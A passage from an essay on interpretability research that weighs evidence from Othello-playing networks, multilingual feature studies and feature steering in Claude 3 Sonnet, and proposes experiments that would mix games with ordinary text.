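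*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even when no language dominated. They could also change the output language by editing a small set of features in the last layers. The pattern is similar in MetaOthello, where a rotation from Othello to Iago worked at every layer except the last, where the network has nearly finished preparing its output.

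Neither study removed the shared tokens. To test their role, researchers could give each language its own numerals, names and punctuation, then train otherwise identical models. If the shared features appeared less reliably across training runs, as in mOthello, the shared tokens would be an important part of the explanation. If not, the common subject matter would probably be enough to align the languages.

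As with relabelled games, features shared between languages don't show how a model handles conflicting rules. The date example would test that.

### The dispute over toy tasks

Critics can object that researchers choose games because tracking the board is the best way to predict the moves, whereas ordinary text offers many shortcuts that a language model may rely on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list scalability and generalisability among the open problems of this kind of interpretability. They also doubt whether current methods suffice for the failures that matter most for safety. But games have shortcuts too, and researchers can measure them. The network trained on championship games usually made legal moves but failed the tests of whether it tracked the board. With a suite of games, researchers can vary how well a shortcut works and record when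 a network stops relying on it.

A more practical criticism is that researchers no longer need stand-ins, because they can study large models directly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Templeton and colleagues identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming that it was the bridge.

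Defenders of toy tasks can answer that this experiment doesn't test an exact prediction. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum shows that it influences the output, but no rule specifies what Claude should then say about itself. Such a strong edit may also produce activations that never occur in normal use. When researchers edit Othello-GPT's activations to flip a disc, the rules of the game determine which moves should become legal, so they can measure partial success by counting errors.

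The best philosophical argument for the toy results is that they refute a deflationary view, described by Beckmann and Queloz, that language models only match surface statistics because they learn only to predict the next token. Othello-GPT learned in the same way and still built an internal model of the board that it uses. A sceptic can reply that any good predictor will contain something that correlates with the process behind its data, and that correlation alone doesn't make something a representation. Beckmann and Queloz answer that, to count as a representation, a feature must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour and help explain its success. The experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal board show that it meets the first requirement and, since the model then predicted the right legal moves for the edited boards, arguably the second.

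That refutes only the claim that next-token training can never produce more than surface statistics. A more modest sceptic can accept the Othello-GPT result and still hold that a particular language model mostly uses shortcuts on a particular task. Beckmann and Queloz take a position close to this, arguing that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude ones in the same model. Studying a game cannot show which kind of mechanism a language model uses to answer a given question.

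Defenders have a stronger case on methods, because games expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Garg's floor shows that a list of who placed each disc beats a published probe, and the same test then weakened the claims about New York and about users. Critics can reply that mistakes found in a small network may not be the ones that matter in a large one. The scores for user attributes meant little because the conversations openly revealed those attributes, whereas a list of Othello moves does not directly state the board. Garg had to choose a new floor for each claim by considering what the relevant text revealed.

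An experiment that combines games with ordinary text would narrow this disagreement. Researchers could continue training a pretrained model on ordinary text mixed with Othello and NoMidFlip games, some introduced by a sentence stating the rules. They would still know the correct boards and could compute how the odds should shift with each move. The model would also have the size, vocabulary and earlier training that critics say the small networks lack. If the middle-layer circuit from MetaOthello reappeared in this model, the case for looking for a similar circuit in how language models read dates would be much stronger.
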